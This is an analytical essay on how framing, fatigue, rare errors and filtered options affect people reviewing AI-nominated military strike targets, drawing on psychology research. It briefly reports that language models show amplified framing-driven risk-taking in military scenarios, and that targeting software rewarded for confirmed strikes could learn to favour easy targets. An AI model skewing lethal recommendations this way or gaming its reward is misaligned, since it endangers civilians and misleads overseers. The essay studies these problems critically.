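The two certain options have the same result, and so do the two gambles. On average, each option saves 200 people.

Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had published two years earlier, explains the reversal by people's declining sensitivity to larger numbers. The difference between 0 and 200 lives feels greater than the difference between 400 and 600. In a later version, they estimated that subjective value grows roughly as the amount raised to the power of 0.88. Ignoring the theory's separate adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, the values are:

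- For gains, saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93, so the certain option is more attractive.
- For losses, 400 certain deaths weigh 400^0.88 ≈ 195, and the gamble weighs ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186, so the gamble seems less bad.

Later studies found the same effect, but it was usually smaller. The average effect in Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers was 0.31 standard deviations. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people and found an effect of about 0.60. If people choose the certain option half the time on average, an effect of 0.31 means that about 57 per cent choose it under one wording and 43 per cent under the other. With an effect of 0.60, the figures are about 63 and 37 per cent.

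People may also have good reasons to answer differently when the wording changes. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, since it leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. David Mandel (2014) found that the framing effect disappeared when the wording specified exact numbers.

### Ninety per cent or one in ten

Suppose the software replaces nomination B with a person, whom it describes as "90% likely combatant". It could instead present the same estimate as "one chance in ten of a civilian". The first wording draws attention to the purpose of the strike and the second to its possible victim. If the reviewer's threshold for striking is close to 90 per cent, the wording may change her decision.

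This is closer to telling a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate than to the disease problem, which offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) found that survival or death wording affected physicians' choices between cancer treatments as well as patients', so expertise does not guarantee protection against framing.

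The two descriptions also give different information. With "90% likely combatant", the remaining 10 per cent could stand for a civilian, a friendly soldier or a shadow on the image. "One chance in ten of a civilian" specifies the civilian risk but leaves open whether the person is otherwise a combatant. In a fair test, researchers would first tell every participant that the person must be either a combatant or a civilian. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a response to extra information for a framing effect.

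A third wording describes the policy instead of the individual: "Of every 100 people nominated at this score, about ten are civilians." This makes it easier to see that errors add up over many strikes, which a reviewer can miss when she judges nominations one at a time.

The research on officers mostly concerns other kinds of frame. Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, surveyed about 300 Army officers and found them more willing to take risks in combat decisions than in financial ones. These decisions differ in what is at stake as well as in how the question is worded. *Risk preferences in future military leaders* found that West Point cadets were risk averse on average, but this doesn't show how much a change of wording would affect them.

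Roblyer (2009) studied the decision to strike more directly, in two experiments where military officers and defence civilians weighed attacking a target against avoiding civilian casualties. His model predicted that they would weigh the same benefits and costs differently depending on whether their side was winning or losing. But losing a war can be a good reason to value a target more, unlike seeing "one in ten" on a screen instead of "10%".

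Jang and colleagues planned a more direct test in *Shaping Choices* (2025). Participants would read about a high-value target or the disarming of a roadside bomb. The text would be framed positively or negatively, and written in military jargon or in language simplified by AI. They predict in the abstract that positive, simplified wording will increase compliance, but the abstract contains no results, so it is not yet evidence that wording has this effect.

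If a language model helps write a recommendation, wording can also affect it before a person sees it. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models often made risky choices in the way prospect theory predicts, and that framing effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. If an analyst asks such a model how to "prevent further losses", it may propose a riskier strike than if she had asked how to "protect recent gains", and rewording its answer in neutral terms would not make the proposed strike less risky.

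### Six expected civilians

The estimate of civilian harm beside each nomination looks more factual than a label or a frame. The "6" beside A could come from a calculation like this:

20 residents × 60% at home × 50% of those at home killed or injured = 6

Suppose planners could justify any estimate from 10 to 30 residents, with 40 to 80 per cent of them at home and 30 to 70 per cent of those at home killed or injured. The casualty estimate could then range from about 1 to 17. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the screen shows only a single digit, with no indication that it rests on assumptions.

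An average of six can also describe very different situations. Six people might always be in danger, or there might be an equal chance of twelve people being in danger and of nobody being in danger. In the second case, the reviewer could wait until the building is empty, but she would need to know that six was an average of twelve and zero.

The estimate also depends on what planners count. Many methods leave out secondary explosions, which would matter most for nomination C, the ammunition store. The queue's estimate of eight people killed or injured doesn't include a damaged water main or the families who lose their homes.

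Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the strike is lawful. International humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates, and no formula converts casualties into military advantage. In the earlier example, planners rated A's military value at 6 out of 10, and A also had six expected casualties. A reviewer who saw the two sixes side by side on a screen might treat them as balanced, although they measure different things.

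Armed forces have given such numbers more influence by attaching rules to them. The United States used non-combatant casualty cut-off values, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a more senior officer's approval to strike, but had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. These thresholds determined who made the decision, not whether the strike was lawful. But if the limit is five and the software colours everything below it green, B's three expected casualties may look like harm that somebody has already approved. They could still be excessive if the command post has been empty for a week.

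Commanders have previously mistaken measurements for what they were meant to measure. During the Vietnam War, the American Hamlet Evaluation System combined indicators such as enemy presence and government control to track whether villages were becoming secure. Some of the inputs were subjective and officials manipulated others, so the results looked more objective than they were. Critics call the broader mistake of disregarding whatever is hard to measure the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time.

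Removing the estimates would create other problems. A reviewer who sees only "civilians nearby" can't tell that A endangers more people than D, and a vague phrase may be easier to dismiss than a number. Written estimates also let investigators compare expected casualties with actual ones. If strikes with six expected casualties cause ten on average, planners can correct their method, and a headquarters can ask why nobody noticed the error sooner.

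A better display would show A's estimate as "about 6, plausibly 1 to 17; assumes 60% of residents are at home; excludes secondary explosions". It could describe the expected military advantage in a sentence instead of a score, and prompt the reviewer to write why the harm would or would not be excessive. This would take longer than reading a green number, but it would leave a record of her reasons that a lawyer could challenge before the strike.

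## What happens to judgment over a long run of nominations?

A reviewer who writes careful reasons for the first nomination of a shift may not do so for the two-hundredth. The earlier case of 40 nominations in 20 minutes left this out. People tend to blame any decline on fatigue, but at least four effects can make late decisions differ from early ones:

| Effect | What changes | Example in targeting |
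|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | She notices fewer faint or brief signals the longer she watches | After an hour of live video, she misses a child who crosses the yard in two seconds |
| Shifted decision criterion | She sees the same signs of error but needs more of them before she rejects | After a hundred sound nominations, she lets a doubtful one through |
| Dependence on the previous case | Her last few answers influence the next one | After ten approvals, she feels that a rejection is due |
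| Depletion of effort | She thinks less and takes the easier option | Near the end of the shift, she stops opening the files |

A break might restore her vigilance or effort, but it won't correct a criterion that has shifted because errors are rare.

Vigilance is the ability to keep attending to a dull task. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. A drone crew watching a live feed has a similar task, but someone reviewing a target queue usually doesn't, because the images stay on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, and medical screening, where experts look at each image until they choose to move on. Falling vigilance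 is therefore probably a bigger problem for the analyst who finds targets in video than for the person who checks the resulting nominations.

### Parole rulings before and after a meal

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and so makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence for it comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, for roughly six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65 per cent after a break.

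Danziger and his co-authors suggested that judges who had made many decisions chose the easier option of refusing and leaving the prisoner where he was. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned whether the order of cases was random. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline in favorable rulings remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

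Glöckner objects that an unbiased judge could produce a similar curve. Suppose a judge has seven minutes left before lunch. She hears the next case if it looks short and otherwise leaves it until after the break. Because favourable rulings take longer, refusals fill the last places before the break and more of the approvals come just after it. In Glöckner's simulations, this habit produced a drop in approvals about as steep as the one in the parole data. When the simulated judge could not foresee how long a case would take, a drop of only about 15 per cent remained, and it depended on a step in the original analysis that removed the last 5 per cent of cases.

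Two of the original researchers have since collected new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues analysed 804 rulings without removing the last cases. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent as judges got further from a break. The pattern held for prisoners with and without lawyers, and the researchers found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause.

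An order effect in these boards is therefore likely, but it is less than half as large as the 2011 study reported. Fatigue may be the cause, but Meier and colleagues did not measure it, and they acknowledge that hunger or a worsening mood could produce the same pattern.

A headquarters studying its own logs could make the mistake Glöckner describes. If reviewers leave the longest files for the next shift, most decisions in the last hour will be quick, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that tired reviewers are rushing.

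### Does a long shift make people decide worse?

The parole researchers drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and effortful choice use up a limited mental resource. Large replications have found almost no effect. Glöckner cites one with 2,142 people in 23 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Another, organised by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021), tested over 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found 0.06. Glöckner puts the original parole decline at 1.96 on the same scale, so to explain it, depletion would have to be almost 50 times as strong in the hearing room as in the first replication. But laboratory tasks usually last minutes, so they can't rule out an effect of working for eight hours.

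Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of the effect of long shifts in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

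The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool of patients in more or less random order. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. In every main test, the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

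This is strong evidence against a large effect in that kind of work. It doesn't show that the nurses were equally accurate all day, because the study didn't measure whether their ratings were right. The nurses also worked more slowly than the reviewer in the invented queue. They handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, with breaks, while a reviewer who spends a minute on each nomination gets through that many in 21 minutes.

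Apparently conflicting evidence comes from *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), which examined two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of visits that began between 8 and 9 a.m. and in 8.0 per cent of those after 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose during the morning, fell after lunch and rose again. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, nor did X-ray referrals for back pain.

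Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes to decision fatigue, but another possible explanation is that soldiers who are really ill go to the clinic first thing in the morning. Andersson and colleagues saw a time-of-day pattern in their pilot data that looked like fatigue, but decided not to test it because the mix of patients changed over the day. Andersson and colleagues' overlap comparison avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight than the larger Israeli dataset.

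Neither study examines decisions that closely resemble a decision about a strike. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including 13 from healthcare, five from financial analysis and two from the courts, but none from a military setting.

If depletion does affect reviewers, it will push them toward whichever option takes less effort. For the parole boards, that was refusal. In a target queue where approving takes one click and rejecting requires a typed reason, a tired reviewer would approve more targets. If approval required the longer form, tiredness would lead to fewer strikes. The parole decisions are therefore not evidence that exhausted officers become cautious.

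### After a run of similar decisions

Even a rested reviewer's previous answers can affect her next one. In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires, and found that all three groups tended to decide the opposite way from the previous case. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they had just granted it. Loan officers were up to 8 points less likely to approve an application after approving one, when their pay gave them little reason to be accurate. Umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike.

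The umpires are the most useful comparison because cameras record where each ball went, so the researchers could show that some of the reversals were mistakes and not responses to a different kind of pitch. The effect was stronger for pitches near the edge of the zone, where the umpire had the most reason to be unsure.

Chen and his co-authors think the gambler's fallacy is the most likely explanation. People expect a random sequence to alternate more than it does, so a long run of one answer makes the other seem overdue. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong and the errors are independent. Ten correct nominations in a row will occur about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), and the eleventh still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. A reviewer who rejects it because she hasn't rejected anything for a while has probably rejected a genuine target. The same mistake after a run of rejections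 is worse, since she may approve a strike because an approval seems due.

The previous case can also change how the next one looks. A truck with long shapes under a tarpaulin may seem less like a launcher after an unmistakable rocket launcher than after an empty field. Chen and his co-authors could not completely rule out such contrast effects.

Meier and colleagues found the opposite pattern on parole boards, where a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it in the next case. One possible reason is that similar cases arrived together, in which case the earlier decision may not have influenced the later one.

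Errors in targeting software may well occur in clusters. If two nominations rely on the same outdated map, finding that one is wrong is a good reason to check the other more closely. A reviewer should therefore take a past error into account when later nominations could share its cause, but a run of sound nominations doesn't mean an error is due. To separate a sensible response from a bias, researchers would have to randomise the order of nominations and know which ones were wrong.

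### When wrong nominations become rare

A person's decision criterion can shift even when they are not tired and are not reacting irrationally to past cases. Signal detection theory explains this by separating the criterion from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two things apart.

For a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes, the signal is a wrong nomination. Suppose that, on a scale of how suspicious nominations seem to her, sound ones average 0 and wrong ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, so here d′ = 2. She rejects every nomination that seems more suspicious than her criterion. With a criterion of 1, halfway between the averages, she would catch 84 per cent of wrong nominations and reject 16 per cent of sound ones.

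The best criterion depends on how common errors are. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a suspicion level of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a sound one. Let *p* be the share of nominations that are wrong. If both mistakes are equally costly, she should reject when the nomination is more likely wrong than sound:

e^(2*x* − 2) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > 1

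Solving for *x* gives her best criterion:

best criterion = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

Now suppose the software improves, and wrong nominations fall from 20 to 2 per cent of the queue:

| Wrong nominations in the queue | Best criterion | Wrong nominations caught | Sound nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer's eyesight, effort and d′ are the same in both rows. She catches a much smaller share of errors with the better software because a suspicious nomination is now more likely to be a sound one that looks odd. If she kept her old criterion of 1.69, she would catch about nine more wrong nominations in every 1,000 but also reject about 43 more sound ones, which is a worse result if both mistakes count equally.

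A headquarters that monitored only the share of errors caught might think its reviewers were tired and send them to rest. It could avoid this mistake by also recording the share of sound nominations they reject. Fatigue or inattention would usually lower d′, but this reviewer's d′ stays at 2 while both rates fall.

The example also shows that improving the software reduces wrongful approvals by a smaller proportion than it reduces the software's errors. When the software makes a tenth as many errors, the number of wrong nominations she approves per 1,000 falls from 76 to about 17, little more than a fifth of the earlier figure. If the headquarters then processed five times as many nominations, about 83 wrong ones would get through, more than before the upgrade.

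### Giving a wrongful strike more weight

Let *k* be the number of missed targets that a commander would accept to avoid one wrongful strike, as in the comparison of the four designs. The best criterion becomes:

best criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *k*)) ÷ d′

With d′ = 2, this gives:

| Weight on a wrongful strike (*k*) | Caught when 20% are wrong | Caught when 2% are wrong | Sound nominations rejected per 1,000 when 2% are wrong |
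|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 17% | 2 |
| 10 | 93% | 58% | 36 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 91% | 255 |

A larger weight makes the reviewer stricter, but she still catches a smaller share of errors when they become rare. Raising the weight from 1 to about 12 as the software improves would keep her catching 62 per cent of them.

The last column shows why commanders may not accept this. With a weight of 100, the reviewer rejects 255 sound nominations to catch 18 wrong ones. Most of her rejections are false alarms, and her superiors may start to see her as an obstacle. A headquarters that wants her to keep a strict criterion has to tell her what weight to use and accept that she will turn down sound targets. Otherwise she will probably infer the weight from which mistakes get her into trouble.

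She can avoid the trade-off only by raising d′, for example with a fresh image or a second source. If d′ were 3 with a weight of 10, she would catch 83 per cent of wrong nominations even when only 2 per cent were wrong, and would reject about 20 sound ones per 1,000 instead of 36.

### Rare targets in X-rays and luggage

People shift in the direction the theory predicts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that searchers become much less accurate when targets are rare, a result now known as the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

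That shift is smaller than the optimal one given by the formula. If people who miss 7 per cent of targets at equal odds are using the midpoint as their criterion, their d′ is about 2.95. With one target per hundred images and equal costs, they would miss 53 per cent if they used the best criterion. Wolfe's participants seem to have shifted their criterion only part of the way there, perhaps because they regarded a miss as the worse mistake. The fall from 62 to 17 per cent in the invented queue may therefore be larger than it would be with a real reviewer.

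It is well established that people need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift of 1.80 standard deviations in the amount of evidence required. People's sensitivity did not change reliably. The average shift is probably too high, since small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

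*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also showed the effect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer could similarly become good at catching a common error, such as a tractor labelled as a launcher, and still miss a school that appears once in a thousand nominations.

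People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. The invented example leaves this out by assuming that the reviewer always gathers the same evidence. If she closes the image before checking the yard, she has less evidence and also applies a stricter test before acting on it.

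### Reviewers who never learn the answer

In most of these experiments, unlike in targeting, participants often learn immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people received feedback after every trial than when they received none. People learn that targets are rare when feedback repeatedly confirms that nothing was there.

Without feedback, the shift against reporting rare targets can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, and the bias appeared only when they got feedback. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback widened the rare category to include items they would previously have left out.

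A reviewer of nominations may wait days to learn whether a target was genuine, or never find out. If she behaves like the participants without feedback, her criterion may hardly change when the software improves. It could also drift, so that she finds fault with sound nominations because she expects some errors and accepts weaker evidence of them.

But she may still learn the error rate in other ways. A briefing might tell her that the software is 98 per cent accurate. If nobody reports back unless a strike has gone visibly wrong, silence after each approval can also seem like confirmation. She would then count wrongful strikes that nobody investigates as correct, and think errors are even rarer than they are.

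The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and others tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that improved detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Planting known errors in a target queue uses the same principle and could also increase false alarms.

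Rewarding people for finding rare targets also helps, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced people more than reward did. Telling reviewers that a wrongful strike is a hundred times as bad as a missed target may therefore not make them as strict as the formula requires.

### What applies to decisions about strikes

None of the studies described here tested drone crews, imagery analysts or reviewers of nominations. The low-prevalence effect is the most likely of the four to matter in a target queue, because it has appeared in many visual tasks and among professionals, and because armed forces want software that is rarely wrong. How much it matters depends on what reviewers believe the error rate is, and an experiment could ask them.

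The same effect would harm different people at different stages. An analyst searching hours of video for a rare launcher will tend to miss it, which endangers the soldiers within its range. A reviewer checking the resulting nominations for rare errors will tend to approve a wrong one, putting whoever is in the building at risk.

It is also plausible that officers would tend to switch their answer after a run of similar decisions, since people in three very different professions did so. The effects were only a few percentage points and would matter most for borderline nominations. The claim that officers become reckless after several hours of deciding has the weakest support. Armed forces still have good reasons to limit shifts, because losing sleep is a different problem from making many decisions, and the comparison that found no effect in Swedish nurses mostly covered ordinary daytime hours.

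## Which options never reach the screen?

A reviewer who catches every wrong nomination can still make a poor decision if the best course of action isn't on her screen. Targeting software affects her option set, meaning the alternatives she sees or considers, before it ranks, scores or labels anything.

Suppose a headquarters wants to stop rocket fire from a town. Staff who start with that problem might consider striking the launcher, following it to the place where its crew collects rockets, or blocking the road. Targeting software starts with objects. It finds a truck, classifies it as a rocket launcher and nominates it as a target. The reviewer is then deciding whether to strike that truck rather than how to stop the rockets.

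Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. All three stages concern what counts as a target and where it is. What to do about the target is a separate question, and at least six answers other than an immediate strike can drop out before anyone asks it:

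| Alternative | What it could mean for nomination A | Why it may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Strike once the truck has left the houses | The ranking formula counts a target that moves as lost |
| Keep observing | Follow the truck to the rocket store | The software earns no credit for information gained |
| Capture | Seize the truck and question the crew | The system has no data on nearby patrols |
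| Warn | Give residents time to leave | The system has no data on how long they need |
| Use another means | Jam the crew's radios or block the road | The software searches only aircraft and munitions |
| Do nothing | Accept the risk and leave the truck alone | The screen offers only "strike" and "reject as wrong" |

### Where the alternatives drop out

Waiting can disappear because of the objective that the software optimises. One of the ranking formulas described earlier put A first largely because the truck had a 70 per cent chance of moving within the hour. But a truck that leaves the houses for an open road also becomes safer to strike. Suppose a drone can keep track of it 80 per cent of the time if it moves, a strike on the road would cause one expected civilian casualty instead of six, and the crew will not fire during the hour:

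| | Strike now | Follow for an hour, then strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of striking the truck | 100% | 86% |
| Expected civilian casualties | 6 | 2.4 |

Following the truck cuts the expected casualties by about 60 per cent but carries a 14 per cent chance of losing it. A commander might reasonably choose either, especially if the crew could fire sooner. A queue sorted by urgency makes A look like the target to strike first, but the reason it ranks as urgent is also the reason waiting might be better.

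Developers can also reward the wrong thing by accident. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. If developers reward confirmed strikes, software may be even less likely to suggest watching a truck, because watching produces no strike to confirm.

Other options are missing because the data doesn't cover them. A system that combines satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and aircraft positions can't propose a capture if it has no data on where the patrols are. Similarly, records of past operations may show what happened after each strike, but they can't show what would have happened without it, so software trained on them learns little about the effects of not striking.

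A filter can then remove options that the data does cover. If the invented queue shows only nominations that score above 0.80, the reviewer sees A, B and C, each of which endangers civilians. She doesn't see D, the air-defence radar, which scored 0.79, has the highest military value and endangers nobody.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which software that filtered a hotel's camera feeds lost a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. The software gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted stronger matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. An enemy can exploit such filters. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side struck decoy artillery and lost about half its forces while the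 real threats moved freely.

People also filter out options. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' illustrative case, the targeting analyst had asked for options using only the aircraft and other assets already on station, so the only munition available was the one with the larger blast radius. That request would have excluded a smaller munition from a base 40 minutes away, and the commander and the lawyer would never have considered it.

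The design of the screen can remove the remaining options. If "reject" means both "this isn't a launcher" and "this is a launcher, but not now", a reviewer who wants to wait has to choose it and may delete the nomination. She might approve the strike to avoid losing the target. Buttons for "hold", "keep watching" and "ask for other means" would be easy to add, but they would only help if someone received the request and acted on it.

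### Causes missing from a diagram

An experienced officer may not notice the missing options. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, to show the reasons a car might fail to start.

Some students saw a tree with six branches plus one for "all other problems", while others saw a shortened tree with three branches plus "all other problems". Both groups read a warning that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

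Students who saw the shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that this category should have grown sixfold in one version, from 7.8 to 46.8 failures in every 100, but only doubled. That gives roughly these estimates:

| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree, if students had noticed | Shortened tree, actual |
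|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | 84 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | 16 |

Students assigned only about eight of the missing branches' 39 failures to "all other problems" and spread the other 31 over the causes they could still see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

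Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. People may be unable to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Each explanation would call for a different change to a target queue. Naming the alternatives would help a reviewer who can't think of them, and clearer categories would help one who is unsure where they belong. A reviewer who trusts the designer too much would need to know which options the software did not evaluate.

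The students judged the probabilities of different reasons a car won't start and didn't have to choose an action, so the study can't show how often an officer deciding whether to strike would overlook the option to wait. But it does suggest that a general warning, such as "other options may be available", would do little. The students had received a similar warning and an explicit category for whatever was missing, while many strike screens may have neither.

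### What an extra option can do

People may not choose "do nothing" even when it is on the screen. Action bias is a tendency to act even when doing nothing would probably work better. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied it in 286 penalty kicks for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007). The goalkeepers jumped left or right for 94 per cent of the kicks, although they saved a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and only about one in seven when they jumped. The researchers suggest that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still because everyone expects them to jump.

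In the comparison, the goalkeeper stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks, and if goalkeepers stayed there more often, players would aim for the corners more. Still, the explanation helps resolve an apparent conflict with the example of the tennis player with a food allergy, in which people blamed a harmful omission less than a harmful act. Which of the two feels worse may depend on what others expect, so a headquarters that praises officers for the number of targets they clear could make doing nothing feel worse than acting.

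Adding a poor option can also change how people choose between two good ones. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this decoy effect in 1982. In an example from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008), 32 of 100 students chose a combined print and online magazine subscription for $125 over an online one for $59. When he added a print-only subscription that also cost $125, 84 of 100 chose the combined one. No one chose the print-only subscription, but it made the combined one look like a bargain.

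Suppose the reviewer can strike A now, with six expected civilian casualties, or follow it for an hour, with 2.4. The software adds a third option, an immediate strike with a larger bomb and nine expected casualties. This is clearly worse than the smaller strike, since it is no more likely to destroy the truck. It is not as clearly worse than waiting, because waiting might lose the target. Adding the larger bomb could therefore make the smaller strike look moderate and make the reviewer less likely to wait.

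Software that lists every combination of aircraft and munition would produce such decoys unintentionally. Human staffs can add them on purpose, and Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs about officials who offer a leader a choice of nuclear war, surrender or the present policy. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect mostly appeared when people compared numbers in a table, and tended to vanish when they saw pictures of the options. A target queue is often a table of numbers, but these experiments tested consumer choices, and no one has measured the effect on strikes.

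### When people and computers both propose

Designers who try to fill the gaps by having the reviewer and the software generate options together may get worse performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people do a simulated control task under various levels of automation. Each level assigned four jobs to the person, the computer or both: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Performance was significantly worse when people and computers generated options together than when either did so alone.

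*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for those that reached the deadline. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

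Students dealt with fewer boxes when they shared the planning with the computer than when they planned alone and the computer only helped carry out the plan. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating strategies overloaded them, but the students who planned alone generated all their own strategies and still dealt with more boxes. Comparing their own ideas with the computer's may have slowed down the students who shared the planning.

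By contrast, the fewest boxes reached the deadline at two of the more automated levels. At one, the computer generated the options and the student selected from them. At the other, they generated options together and the computer selected. Joint planning can therefore slow people down and still leave fewer targets overlooked. Whether speed or overlooking fewer targets matters more depends on the mission.

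A target queue most resembles the level that Endsley and Kaber call "rigid system", where the computer generates the options and the person chooses among them. Performance at that level did not differ significantly from performance when the computer also made the choice. With only 30 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Every box was also a proper target, so the task had no equivalent of a person discovering that a strike was the wrong response.

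### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, argues that software can remove a commander's choice without anyone overruling her, which he calls the triage trap. In his example, a commander faces a screen full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building. She can approve or refuse it, but she sees none of the rival targets or interpretations that the software has filtered out.

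Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the commander can see the rival targets but gives them too little weight. The two problems need different remedies. Training might make her more sceptical of the highlighted building, but she still wouldn't know about the one next door. Rules about who may authorise a strike don't help either, because they only work if the commander can see the alternatives. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, other targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He accepts that some of his safeguards would have to give way to speed in missile defence.

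His evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites press reports about the Lavender system, which he calls politically contested. He also acknowledges that Patriot crews in 2003 could see the information that contradicted the software but weighed it wrongly. In the hotel exercise, the analyst eventually found the missing man. None of these cases shows how often a commander sees only one target. This may be more common in strikes on moving targets than in planned campaigns, where staff work from a database of thousands, according to Defense One.

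Two of Talbert's safeguards would also fail to address the missing options. He proposes that different people find a target and authorise the strike, but both could be working from the same filtered list. He also wants the decision-maker to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria at that moment, but she could do this well without considering any alternative. Asking her why striking is better than waiting would test the option set more directly.

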